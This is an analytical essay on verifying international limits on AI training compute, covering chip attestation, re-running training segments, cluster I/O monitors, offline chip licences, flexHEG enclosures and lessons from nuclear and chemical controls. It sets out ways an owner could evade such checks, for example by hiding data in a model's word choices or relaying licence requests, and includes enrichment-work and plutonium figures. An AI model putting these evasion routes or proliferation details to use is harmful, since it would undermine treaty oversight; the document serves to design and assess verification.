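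To attest a workload, the approved software would have to keep a record as it ran, which might include the number of operations and fingerprints of the training data and of the weights at the beginning and end. The software would also have to stop the owner from running anything it did not record. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that guarantee processors could combine such records from many chips into a single claim, for example that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact number. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but say researchers still have to work out how to identify the code and data when an owner is trying to obscure them.

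Checking a large training run also requires matching up the signatures of thousands of chips. Nvidia has been enlarging the group of chips that can share one protected environment. According to Nvidia, the group on the H100 and H200 can be eight chips and the four switches that connect them, though this mode leaves the links between the chips unencrypted for speed. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists the B200 for both single-chip and multi-chip use in confidential containers, with every chip in the server assigned to one virtual machine.

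Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a server that can divide its eight B300 chips into groups of one, two, four or eight. Two chips in a protected group exchanged data at 510 gigabytes a second, fast enough for demanding workloads. A fault prevented them from running a workload on all eight chips. They also found that a customer cannot obtain signed attestation of the software that controls the switches, or of the routing tables that determine where data can go. An inspector would face the same limitation, and could not confirm from the signatures alone which chips were working together.

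The newest system is much larger. Nvidia describes its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as one security domain of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors.

| System | Largest protected group | Difficulty for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 8 chips | No encryption on the links between chips in the eight-chip mode |
| B300 | 8 chips | No attestation of the switches' control software |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 chips | A run on 7,200 chips spans 100 racks |

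In the abstract of a June 2026 talk, two Nvidia engineers mention a method for covering several machines at once (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). They also list unsolved problems, including how to tie separate components into one trusted system so that nobody can swap a component or relay an answer from a different one. A smuggler could attempt the same kind of relay by forwarding location challenges to a chip in another country.

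The loss of speed looks manageable. Yin and Wang measured almost no slowdown in calculations on the chip itself. Throughput fell by 13 to 27 per cent when serving a language model, because data moved slowly between the chip and the server's main processor. Changing one setting recovered more than half of that loss in one of their tests.

The harder problem is that Nvidia designed these features to protect AI developers from the owners of the servers they use. On 21 October 2026 the company launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers run their models on other companies' servers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Nvidia describes the developer's own software and administrators as trusted. A treaty inspector would need to check on those same administrators, so the product supplies useful components for a workload check but cannot serve as one.

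### Re-running parts of the training

Training produces intermediate versions of a model, and developers save them anyway in case a machine fails. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that inspectors use these snapshots to check the history of a model. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, in a log that the owner cannot alter.
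2. The developer keeps the snapshots, the training code and a record of which data the model saw between them.
3. Inspectors choose some chips and read their logs. The developer has to show which declared training run each fingerprint came from.
4. Inspectors start from one snapshot, repeat the training up to the next one, and check that they get the same weights.

Step 4 can take place on a small cluster that both sides guard and that has no outside connection. The weights and data stay inside the cluster, and the inspectors only need to learn whether the results matched.

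Repeating the whole run would take far too much computing, but inspectors could repeat a sample. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 1,000 equal segments and inspectors repeat ten chosen at random. That takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 320 H100s for 90 days. The inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one fake if the developer has faked 26 per cent of the segments, but a chance of under 10 per cent if it has faked only 1 per cent.

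Repeating a training run may also give slightly different weights, even if nobody cheated. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Thousands of chips working together don't always finish in the same order, and the small differences this causes grow over many training steps. Inspectors can force a fixed order, which may slow the work down, or accept results that are close enough. If they accept too wide a range, a cheat can hide changes inside it.

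Later protocols are meant to set that range more carefully. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights, and bases the permitted difference on measured variation. Cryptographic proofs of training would avoid repetition, but according to the paper they still take too much computation for routine use on large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides the record into blocks and repeats the calculations for chosen blocks inside protected hardware. Fingerprints show whether anyone has altered the stored data, and a numerical comparison shows whether the calculation was right. Each block can be checked separately, so a customer with more protected machines can check more blocks at once.

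Both protocols are meant for customers who want to know whether a provider did the work they paid for. A cheating provider does too little work, whereas a government breaking a treaty does extra work and hides it. Repeating segments of a declared run shows that the run took place, but not what the chips did the rest of the time. Shavit's on-chip logs would reveal an undeclared run, because its fingerprints would match no declared snapshot, but the logs require firmware that the owner cannot defeat. Without such firmware, inspectors would have to combine the repetition with power meters. Baker and colleagues add that someone still has to develop tests for code and data written to fool a partial repetition.

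### Monitors outside the chip

Inspectors could monitor a chip's connections so that they don't have to trust the chip itself. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues suggest placing taps between chips, where they could reveal traffic that doesn't match the declared work. Owners could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would require new hardware next to the chips.

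Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, instead put the monitor where the data centre connects to the outside world. Their device would handle a message in this order:

1. It replaces parts of the message's technical header that could hide a code. The new values come from random numbers that the owner and the inspector generate jointly, so neither can choose them.
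2. It releases messages on a fixed schedule, because tiny delays could also carry a code.
3. It computes a fingerprint of the contents and sends only the fingerprint to the inspector.
4. The owner stores the full message. If the inspector later picks that fingerprint, the owner sends the message to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the declared model really produced it.

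An optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the owner can confirm that no secrets are leaving. The inspector also has splitters for checking the owner's equipment. Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

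The design aims to stop the owner from getting the results of secret training out of the building, or from using the secretly trained model to serve customers, since its answers would not match those of the declared model. It does not prevent the training itself.

Some data could still escape through the wording of answers. A model often has several reasonable next words, and an owner could steer the choice to encode a hidden file. Repeating the computation catches most of this, but rounding differences could still hide about a tenth of a bit per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, an owner could send out 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the owner controls every answer, but it is a serious weakness in a device meant to keep models from being copied out. An owner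 who hid messages in faked hardware failures could send only about a kilobit a day, and at that rate sending the same model would take more than 20 million years.

The best remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, which does this for a leading model with apparently little loss of speed. If other developers adopted similar software, repeating training segments would also become more reliable.

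Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of it in software and expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They rely on guards and inspectors to ensure that the data centre has no other connection, such as a hidden radio or signals sent through the power line.

### Trade secrets, purposes and undeclared chips

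All these methods could reveal less than a human visit would. A chemist who walks through a plant may recognise and remember a competitor's process despite the covers, whereas an inspector who receives a fingerprint cannot reconstruct the message from it. The risk is in places where the full data has to be available for checking. A spy who broke into the secure facility could copy a whole model, including a terabyte of weights that no visitor could memorise. Baker and colleagues therefore want strict vetting of the devices and limits on what they may collect.

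Even a perfect record of a computation would not establish its purpose. Inspectors might confirm that a developer trained a model on 50,000 papers about viruses, but a vaccine company and a weapons programme could both do that. Inspectors could also use agreed tests to check whether the model gives dangerous help, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says this might be possible without direct access to the weights. These tests would check what the model can do, but not what the developer intends to use it for. Baker and colleagues note that even a well-verified rule may fail to address the danger that led governments to adopt it.

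The methods also work only where someone has installed them. A chip in an undeclared warehouse has no power meter, tap or snapshots for an inspector to examine, so Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence to their technical layers. These additions need the least preparation, and an engineer who knows about a secret training run could expose it wherever the chips are. But their success depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal or frightened those people are, which is hard to estimate for a closed military project.

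### Could preparation make it as manageable as nuclear verification?

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that checks on use could work when large models are trained on specialised chips with built-in verification features. For each main obstacle, Baker asks whether states have accepted something as difficult in nuclear arms control.

Secrecy is one obstacle to checking how chips are used, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, so revealing the location of a data centre should be tolerable. Another obstacle is cost, though Baker roughly estimates that inspections would directly cost no more than those for nuclear non-proliferation. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). The lack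 of precedent is also an obstacle, but nuclear inspections expanded in stages. Inspectors started with research reactors before they gained access to all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

The conclusion depends on researchers developing chip inspection methods that are affordable, protect secrets and resist attack, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can expand quickly. Baker also accepts that states are likely to tolerate less expense and intrusion for AI while they consider it a lower priority than nuclear weapons.

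The nuclear record is encouraging but limited. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each type, but those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the count excludes any that went undetected. The first preparation is also far from complete. In the 2025 study, Baker and coauthors expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. The argument therefore supports funding the research, but gives governments little reason to sign a treaty that assumes the research has succeeded.

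### Switching off what inspectors cannot check

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, could take effect before the research is finished. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, while engineers developed tamper-resistant features to replace some of the visits. If inspectors could not verify how chips were being used, the owner would have to switch them off.

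When nuclear inspectors cannot explain a small gap in a plutonium account, the plant normally keeps running while they investigate. Under the draft treaty, doubt about the chips would be enough to stop the work, even if nobody had found a violation. This would give owners a strong reason to make their chips easy to check, whereas under Baker's gradual approach they could keep using them while gaps in the checks remained.

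The low threshold makes checking very difficult. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses only 1 per cent of the computation that 32,000 H100s can do in 90 days, so power meters would have to account for the chips' work with an error of less than 1 per cent. Even at reprocessing plants, where inspectors have had decades to improve their instruments, a 1 per cent error is a serious problem. If inspectors applied the rule strictly with today's methods, they would probably have to switch off many chips that were being used legitimately, or restrict them to a few programs simple enough to verify.

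The treaty's limit on unmonitored chips covers part of what workload checks miss. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored site, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they would reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so at that threshold the treaty would rely on people asking for approval.

Baker's approach is easier to start, since governments could begin with a few sites and voluntary tests. But nuclear inspection improved largely after failures, above all in Iraq, where inspectors uncovered the weapons programme before it was finished. A regime for chips may not get a similar second chance, because the owner of a secretly trained model can copy it to places that inspectors will never find.

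## Building limits into nuclear and chemical materials

Inspectors would have much less to check if nobody could misuse the controlled item. Chip makers might program such a limit into their products, but it can also be a physical property of a material. Since 1855, Britain has let manufacturers buy alcohol free of drinks tax if the seller first makes it unfit to drink. Within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, American scientists proposed a similar treatment for bomb material.

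### Denaturing bomb material

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, advised the US government to seek an international authority that would run every dangerous nuclear activity. The report counted uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production as dangerous. It would have let countries and companies run power reactors themselves, with some supervision, as long as they used denatured fuel.

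Denaturing means mixing in another isotope of the same element, so that the material still works in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. Isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry can't remove the additive. The report estimated that turning the fuel of one reactor using denatured material into a small number of weapons might take two or three years. Even so, denaturing could not replace the authority, because dangerous plants would have to produce the fuel for the safe reactors.

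Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan. On 9 April, twelve days after publishing the report, the State Department (1946) corrected that impression by releasing a statement by twelve scientists from the wartime bomb programme, including Oppenheimer. They said that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. A country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had the plant. Other countries should not count on even a year's warning unless they could be reasonably sure that no such plant existed. Denaturing therefore depended on inspectors finding secret plants, which is one of their hardest jobs.

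### Heat and neutrons in plutonium

Plutonium from a power reactor already contains isotopes that bomb designers do not want. Plutonium-240 often splits on its own, and the neutrons it releases can start the chain reaction too early, which makes the explosion smaller and less predictable. Plutonium-238 decays quickly and heats the metal.

According to National Academies figures, reactor-grade plutonium releases 340 neutrons per gram each second, compared with 52 for weapons-grade plutonium, and 14 watts of heat per kilogram, compared with 2.5. A significant quantity of reactor-grade plutonium, 8 kg, would produce about 110 watts, roughly as much as a bright incandescent light bulb. This would make building a bomb less convenient but would hardly prevent it. The Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) concludes that almost any mixture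 of plutonium isotopes can be made into a weapon, though some are less convenient or efficient.

In 1977 the United States announced that in 1962 it had successfully tested a device made from reactor-grade plutonium. The Australian Safeguards Office's *Plutonium Isotopics* points out that the term then covered any plutonium with more than 7 per cent plutonium-240, whereas the threshold is now 19 per cent. The United States has never disclosed the mixture, which may have been closer to weapons-grade. The office accepts that reactor-grade plutonium could explode, but complains that the argument has distracted attention from plutonium in fuel that spent only a short time in a reactor, which is much closer to the plutonium used in weapons. At least 800 kg of this, or 100 significant quantities, was under safeguards in 1996, and inspectors gave it no extra attention.

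The IAEA treats one plutonium mixture differently. Under the NRC's *§ 75.26 Exemption from IAEA safeguards*, the US government may ask the agency to exempt plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, which is used to power spacecraft. Eight kilograms of this plutonium would give off about 3.6 kilowatts of heat, more than most electric kettles. Enough plutonium-238 can therefore make plutonium too hot to be practical for weapons, but it makes up only a few per cent of the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel.

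### Radiation from spent fuel

Spent fuel is also dangerous to steal. American regulators call it self-protecting if its radiation dose rate, without shielding, is more than 100 rem (a unit of dose) an hour at a distance of about a metre. Durán, Garrett and Garrett (2010), in *Used Fuel Storage Security*, trace this threshold to an estimate that 350 rem would kill half the people exposed to it. The Department of Energy wanted a thief to receive that dose within about three hours, and rounded the resulting rate to 100 rem an hour.

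The international guidelines in NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* let a government guard some fuel one category less strictly while its radiation stays above 100 rem an hour. Earlier calculations found that most American fuel would fall below that threshold after 100 to 150 years, but newer ones by Durán and colleagues put it at about 70. From then on, the dose falls roughly in line with caesium-137, which halves every 30 years. Fuel that reached 100 rem an hour in year 70 would be down to about half a rem by year 300, the longest storage period American planners were considering. Nearly all of its plutonium-239 would remain, because plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to halve.

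The threshold may also be too low, because a lethal dose does not necessarily stop a thief who is willing to die. Durán and colleagues cite research suggesting that it takes about 10,000 rem an hour to incapacitate someone within minutes, and commercial fuel drops below that within a decade of leaving the reactor. They recommend that planners of very long storage not count self-protection as a safeguard. Self-protection is weaker still against a government, which can build a shielded plant and handle the fuel by remote control.

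### Low-enriched fuel

The best built-in limit in the nuclear industry is the uranium-238 that dilutes the uranium-235 in ordinary reactor fuel. At 5 per cent uranium-235, the fuel cannot explode like a bomb, however much of it someone collects. Since 1978 an American-led programme has helped to convert or close more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants that used highly enriched uranium, so there are fewer places to steal it from.

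The limit is weaker than the percentages suggest, because most of the work of enrichment goes into the early stages, when the plant has the most uranium-238 to remove. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that making 5 per cent fuel takes 71 per cent of the work needed to reach 93 per cent. The table applies the same formula to 25 kg of uranium at 93 per cent, about enough for one of the more efficient types of bomb.

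| Starting enrichment | Uranium needed | Work left | Share of total work left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 per cent (natural) | 5,800 kg | 5,050 SWU | 100 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 490 kg | 1,450 SWU | 29 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 120 kg | 490 SWU | 10 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 39 kg | 130 SWU | 3 per cent |

A thief without centrifuges cannot do any of this work, so the limit holds very well against terrorists and most countries, but much less well against a country with an enrichment industry. Holdren estimates that one large power reactor needs the output of about 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges. In theory, the same machines could finish the remaining 1,450 SWU in less than four days, not counting the time to rearrange them.

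Some new reactors use high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which leaves a smaller margin between reactor fuel and bomb material. It contains between 10 and 20 per cent uranium-235 and lets designers build smaller reactors. In June 2024 five scientists warned in an article that bomb makers might be able to use HALEU without enriching it further. The American Nuclear Society disputed the article. In January 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was finalising plans to commission a study of the risk, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). Jill Hruby, the NNSA's head, said the risk would depend on the type of reactor and on the fuel's enrichment, quantity and form.

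Meanwhile, the government is allocating the fuel. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reports a third round of conditional allocations in July, for a small air force reactor and a nuclear-powered mission to Mars. If the warning is right, regulators will have to guard the fuel more heavily or lower the enrichment limit, and lowering it will become more expensive with every reactor designed for fuel enriched to nearly 20 per cent.

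### Additives in chemicals

Denatured alcohol gives industry a cheap solvent, and few people drink it when they can easily buy something else. Denaturing failed badly in the United States during Prohibition, when drinkers lacked that choice. Bootleggers stole industrial alcohol on a large scale and hired chemists to clean it. The government responded in 1926 by requiring more poisonous additives, but people kept drinking it. The journalist Deborah Blum cites estimates that the policy had killed at least 10,000 of them by 1933.

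Drug companies have tried similar methods with medicines. Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose, but it is also a starting material for methamphetamine. From 2012 American companies sold tablets designed to be harder to convert, and in one manufacturer's tests its tablets roughly halved the yield of a common method. This probably had little effect on the national supply, because Mexican traffickers already dominated the market and had largely switched to another starting material. Other companies had replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine, which is much less useful for making methamphetamine, but in 2023 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration unanimously concluded that phenylephrine tablets do not clear a blocked nose.

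Economists have measured the effects of a built-in limit more thoroughly for the painkiller OxyContin. In 2010 its manufacturer introduced a pill that was harder to crush or dissolve, and misuse of the drug fell. But William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found in 2019 that many users had moved to heroin. At least in the first few years, a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented, so the change saved no lives overall.

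Fertiliser makers can mix ammonium nitrate with limestone, which makes it harder to turn into explosives. Britain restricted purer grades in Northern Ireland in 1972, yet the IRA set off large fertiliser bombs in London in the 1990s. In 1998 a committee of the US National Research Council found no additive that was both practical and reliable, and advised against requiring one. Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2010, but American officials found that many roadside bombs there contained the limestone mixture, smuggled in from Pakistan.

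For many dangerous chemicals, no additive is likely to help. Phosgene damages the lungs through the same reactivity that makes it useful for making plastics, so a harmless version would be of little use to a factory.

Markers are a more modest approach, because they make a substance easier to find without making it less dangerous. In December 1988 a bomb made with the plastic explosive Semtex destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Plastic explosives give off very little vapour, so dogs and detectors could easily miss them. A 1991 convention requires manufacturers to add a slowly evaporating chemical that detectors can pick up. Once the convention took effect for a country, that country had three years to use up, mark or destroy most unmarked stock, and fifteen years for stock held by its armed forces and police.

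It is hard to say how many attacks this has prevented, because airports improved their other checks in the same period and bombers could switch to homemade explosives. The convention also had no effect on the Semtex that groups such as the IRA had already received from Libya.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The nearest nuclear equivalent of a programmable limit is a lock on the finished weapon. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in one case with a single American soldier on guard. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The first were mechanical combination locks. Later electronic versions let officials change the codes or unlock only some weapons, and they disable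 a weapon after too many wrong attempts.

A permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, lets only authorised users arm the weapon, whereas a material's isotopic makeup affects all users alike. But the lock protects an owner who wants it to hold. The United States guards the weapons and keeps the codes, so the locks mainly have to delay a thief or a disloyal officer until help arrives.

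Even the owners of nuclear weapons have not always wanted limits built into them. Some American commanders feared that a lost code would stop them from firing in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Air Force kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, which the air force denied. Britain's air force relied on a simple key for its nuclear bombs until it retired the last of them in 1998.

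Ukraine's position was closer to that of a chip buyer who wants to break the lock. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian territory, but Moscow held the codes. Ukraine had a capable missile industry, and by some estimates it could have gained control of the weapons in 12 to 18 months. Instead, it gave them up in exchange for security assurances, money and reactor fuel, and the last warheads left in 1996. The locks were one reason this happened, because they gave diplomats time to negotiate.

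### Fixed and programmable limits

A limit built into a material either stays as the manufacturer made it or weakens at a rate nobody chose. An exporter who has shipped uranium enriched to 20 per cent cannot lower the enrichment to 5 per cent when the buyer's government changes. The limit also applies equally to every user. Denatured alcohol is no more useful to a trusted laboratory than to a bootlegger. Officials can let the laboratory buy pure alcohol instead, but pure alcohol has no built-in limit.

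Governments can get some of the same flexibility by controlling supply. Holdren notes that Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and takes it back after use. Such a reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so the supplier can in effect refuse to renew permission to run it by withholding fuel. But doing so stops the electricity, and it doesn't remove the fuel already delivered or change the limit built into that fuel.

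Fixed limits also have advantages over coded locks. Low-enriched uranium has no key that someone could steal. The buyer can measure the enrichment without trusting the seller, and a foreign government cannot switch the fuel off remotely. Someone who removes the limit from one kilogram must repeat all the work for the next, whereas a leaked code or design flaw may open every lock of the same kind.

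## Building limits into chips

Companies already sell phones and processors that need the right code before certain functions will work. Several engineers have proposed similar limits for AI chips. A government could change these limits or let them expire after the chips are sold. Some designs need only new firmware, while others need a redesigned chip or a sealed case with a second processor inside.

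### Locks in ordinary products

Apple introduced Activation Lock in 2013. Anyone who erases a locked iPhone needs the owner's password to set it up again, so a thief cannot easily resell it. Over the following year, iPhone thefts fell by about 25 per cent in New York and 40 per cent in San Francisco, according to officials there. Thieves could still sell the parts or trick owners into revealing their passwords, but the lock only had to make stealing phones less profitable.

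Intel sells some server processors with extra circuits that stay off until the customer pays for them and installs a signed code. Ansari notes that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, compared their proposal for AI chips with this scheme, which is called Intel On Demand.

Nvidia's experience with cryptocurrency is less encouraging. In 2021 the company halved the speed at which new gaming cards could mine Ethereum, so that the cards would reach gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and in 2022 a mining company, NiceHash, found a way round it on most of the others. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, argues that a licence for AI chips would probably be simpler, because the chip would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. But smugglers of AI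 chips, like the miners, would have a strong financial reason to break such a limit.

### Licences that run out

The 2024 RAND proposal by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues uses offline licensing. The chip counts how much work it has done and slows to 1 per cent of its normal performance once it reaches the limit set by its licence. The owner can deliver the licence on a memory stick, so the chip does not need an internet connection. Officials withhold permission instead of sending a shutdown order, which the owner could block by unplugging a cable.

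Petrie's version is about the simplest possible and stops the chip completely. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. A regulator signs the file, and the chip's firmware then does the following:

1. When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, it looks in its memory for a new licence.
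2. It checks the signature, the name of the chip, and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used.
3. If everything is in order, it permanently records the serial number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles as it works. At zero it halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At about 1.7 billion cycles a second, an H100 would use it up in just under a week.

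Counting cycles is easy, but owners can save them up by leaving chips idle. Licences that expire on a fixed date would prevent this, though the chip would then need a clock that its owner cannot set back. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests counting operations or memory transfers instead. Owners could also store unused licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them, so Petrie proposes that regulators ask for an attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they send more.

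The permanent record needs memory that nobody can reset, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. If each licence uses one bit, 60 bits would last five years with monthly licences but only 14 months with weekly ones. Chips without enough of this memory could generate a random number each time they start and wait for the regulator to sign it, which prevents licences from being reused without keeping any record.

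Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. Nvidia's documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary features, including signed firmware and protection against reinstalling an older version.

### What a 30-day licence stops

Suppose a forbidden customer uses 32,000 H100s for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 90 days. The chips start the run with new 30-day licences, and the regulator refuses to renew them after learning who the customer is. The chips stop after 30 days, a third of the way through the run. If they slowed to 1 per cent of their normal speed instead of stopping, the remaining 60 days of work would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years.

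| Length of licence | Share of the run completed | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 per cent | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 7 days | 8 per cent | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 days | 33 per cent | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 90 days | 100 per cent | 10²⁶ |

A third of this run is still more than three times the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The unfinished model would work, and its developer could save it and continue on other chips. A developer with 96,000 licensed chips could also finish the run before the licences expired. Shorter licences would leave less time for training, but they would give honest owners less time to fix a broken connection to the licensing office before their chips stopped.

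The 30 days apply only to chips that stay switched on. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it loses power, so a smuggler who unplugs the chip for shipping needs an unused licence stored in its memory. With the random-number method, the chip needs a new licence as soon as it starts up in another country. Licences would therefore stop smuggled chips sooner than chips used against the rules in their declared building.

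All this assumes that the regulator knows about the violation. The longest possible period of unauthorised use is

time until the regulator finds out + time left on the licences

If the regulator discovers the run after 60 days and has just renewed the licences for another 30, the developer can finish. A shell company might also keep applying for licences for chips that it no longer has. A computer in Malaysia could forward requests from chips in Shenzhen without the delay mattering, because a licence request has no 13-millisecond deadline. The regulator would therefore have to make renewal depend on inspections or location pings. If a chip missed a check, its licence would not be renewed, even if nobody found the chip.

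### Ten thousand small switches

Firmware licensing depends on a few parts of the chip, and someone who defeats them can ignore the licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to spread the lock across the chip in thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block works independently:

1. When the chip starts, the block's allowance is zero. It generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority.
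2. The authority signs that number and returns it as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key fixed in its circuits, and increases its allowance.
4. It subtracts one for each operation. At zero it stops doing a small but essential job, such as directing data to the left or right.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the essential circuits next to them. Each block needs about 9,000 logic gates to check signatures, or a little under 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Ten thousand blocks would take 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is barely enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure or disturb the power supply. But blocks five times as large would still use only 2.5 per cent of the chip's transistors, so their size is unlikely to rule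 the idea out.

Every block needs its own signature, so this approach requires more signatures than firmware licences do. Renewing the licences of 100,000 chips would take a billion signatures. At 64 bytes each, they would total 64 gigabytes, which is easy to transmit. But the authority would have to use its private key almost constantly, so it could not keep the key in a vault and take it out a few times a year.

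This design gives chips one of the advantages of low-enriched uranium, which is that a violator has to remove the limit from each kilogram separately. Someone who alters thousands of circuits in one chip has to repeat the work on the next. The chip contains no secret that would help, because its public key cannot be used to sign licences. The private key is still a weak point, because a thief who copied it could license every chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips.

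Petrie would also include several kinds of block in case someone breaks the cryptography. One kind stores 10,000 secret random bits, which the authority also has, and requests 50 of them for each new licence. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. If the block accepted one guess a second, trying every combination would take about a year.

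### Limits on connections

A government may want to let a buyer use chips for research or customer service but not for training the largest models. A limit on connections would let each chip exchange data quickly with an approved group of chips and only slowly with others. Kulp and colleagues called their version a "Fixed Set". Ansari reports that another proposal would limit connections outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte a second, whereas an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips.

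When a model with 100 billion parameters is being trained, one complete set of corrections takes up about 200 gigabytes. If a group of chips were limited to sending 1 gigabyte a second in total, it would need 200 seconds to share a set with another group. Ordinary training shares corrections every few seconds, so the limit would make it too slow to be practical. But Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model, trained on three continents, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. On that schedule, the 200 seconds would add about 9 per cent to the training time, though the model might learn somewhat less from each operation.

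Connection limits may therefore become much less useful as distributed training improves. Ansari found no published analysis of what speed limit would block the largest training runs while allowing ordinary scientific computing. The limits also would not stop a small group of chips from running a stolen model.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a more flexible method that uses encryption. A second processor beside each chip encrypts everything the chip sends and gives the decryption key only to approved partners. Cables could then run anywhere, but chips outside the approved group could not read the data they received. The group could change without anyone replacing hardware. As a rough estimate, encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, so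 dedicated encryption circuits would probably have to do it.

### A second processor in a sealed case

The most ambitious designs put many such rules into one device. CNAS (2024) proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip, with tamper-evident hardware as a first step. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) set out a fuller design, often called flexHEG. It combines a guarantee processor, which checks the AI chip's work, with a sealed enclosure that protects both. The idea came from David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research agency that later commissioned Petrie and Aarne's study of the technical options.

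The guarantee processor would ideally sit where all data enters and leaves the AI chip, so that it does not have to rely on the chip's own reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell AI chip. The guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of about half a per cent of the chip's calculations and compare the results. One promising location is the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already uses such cards to keep its cloud customers' data apart.

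The enclosure could contain a mesh of fine wires whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. It also needs a path for air or liquid to carry away as much as 1,200 watts of heat from each chip. If the device detected a breach, it would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip. It could do this by releasing a surge of electricity from capacitors, permanently altering thousands of tiny connections in the chip, or igniting nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperatures. The tamper sensors would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the destruction remotely.

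The sensors need power even when the chip is in a warehouse. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, suggests batteries, power during shipping, or a circuit that destroys the chip when the power runs out. The last option would stop a thief from getting past the sensors by waiting for the battery to die. It could also destroy an honest owner's chips after a long delay at customs.

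### Counting operations across many chips

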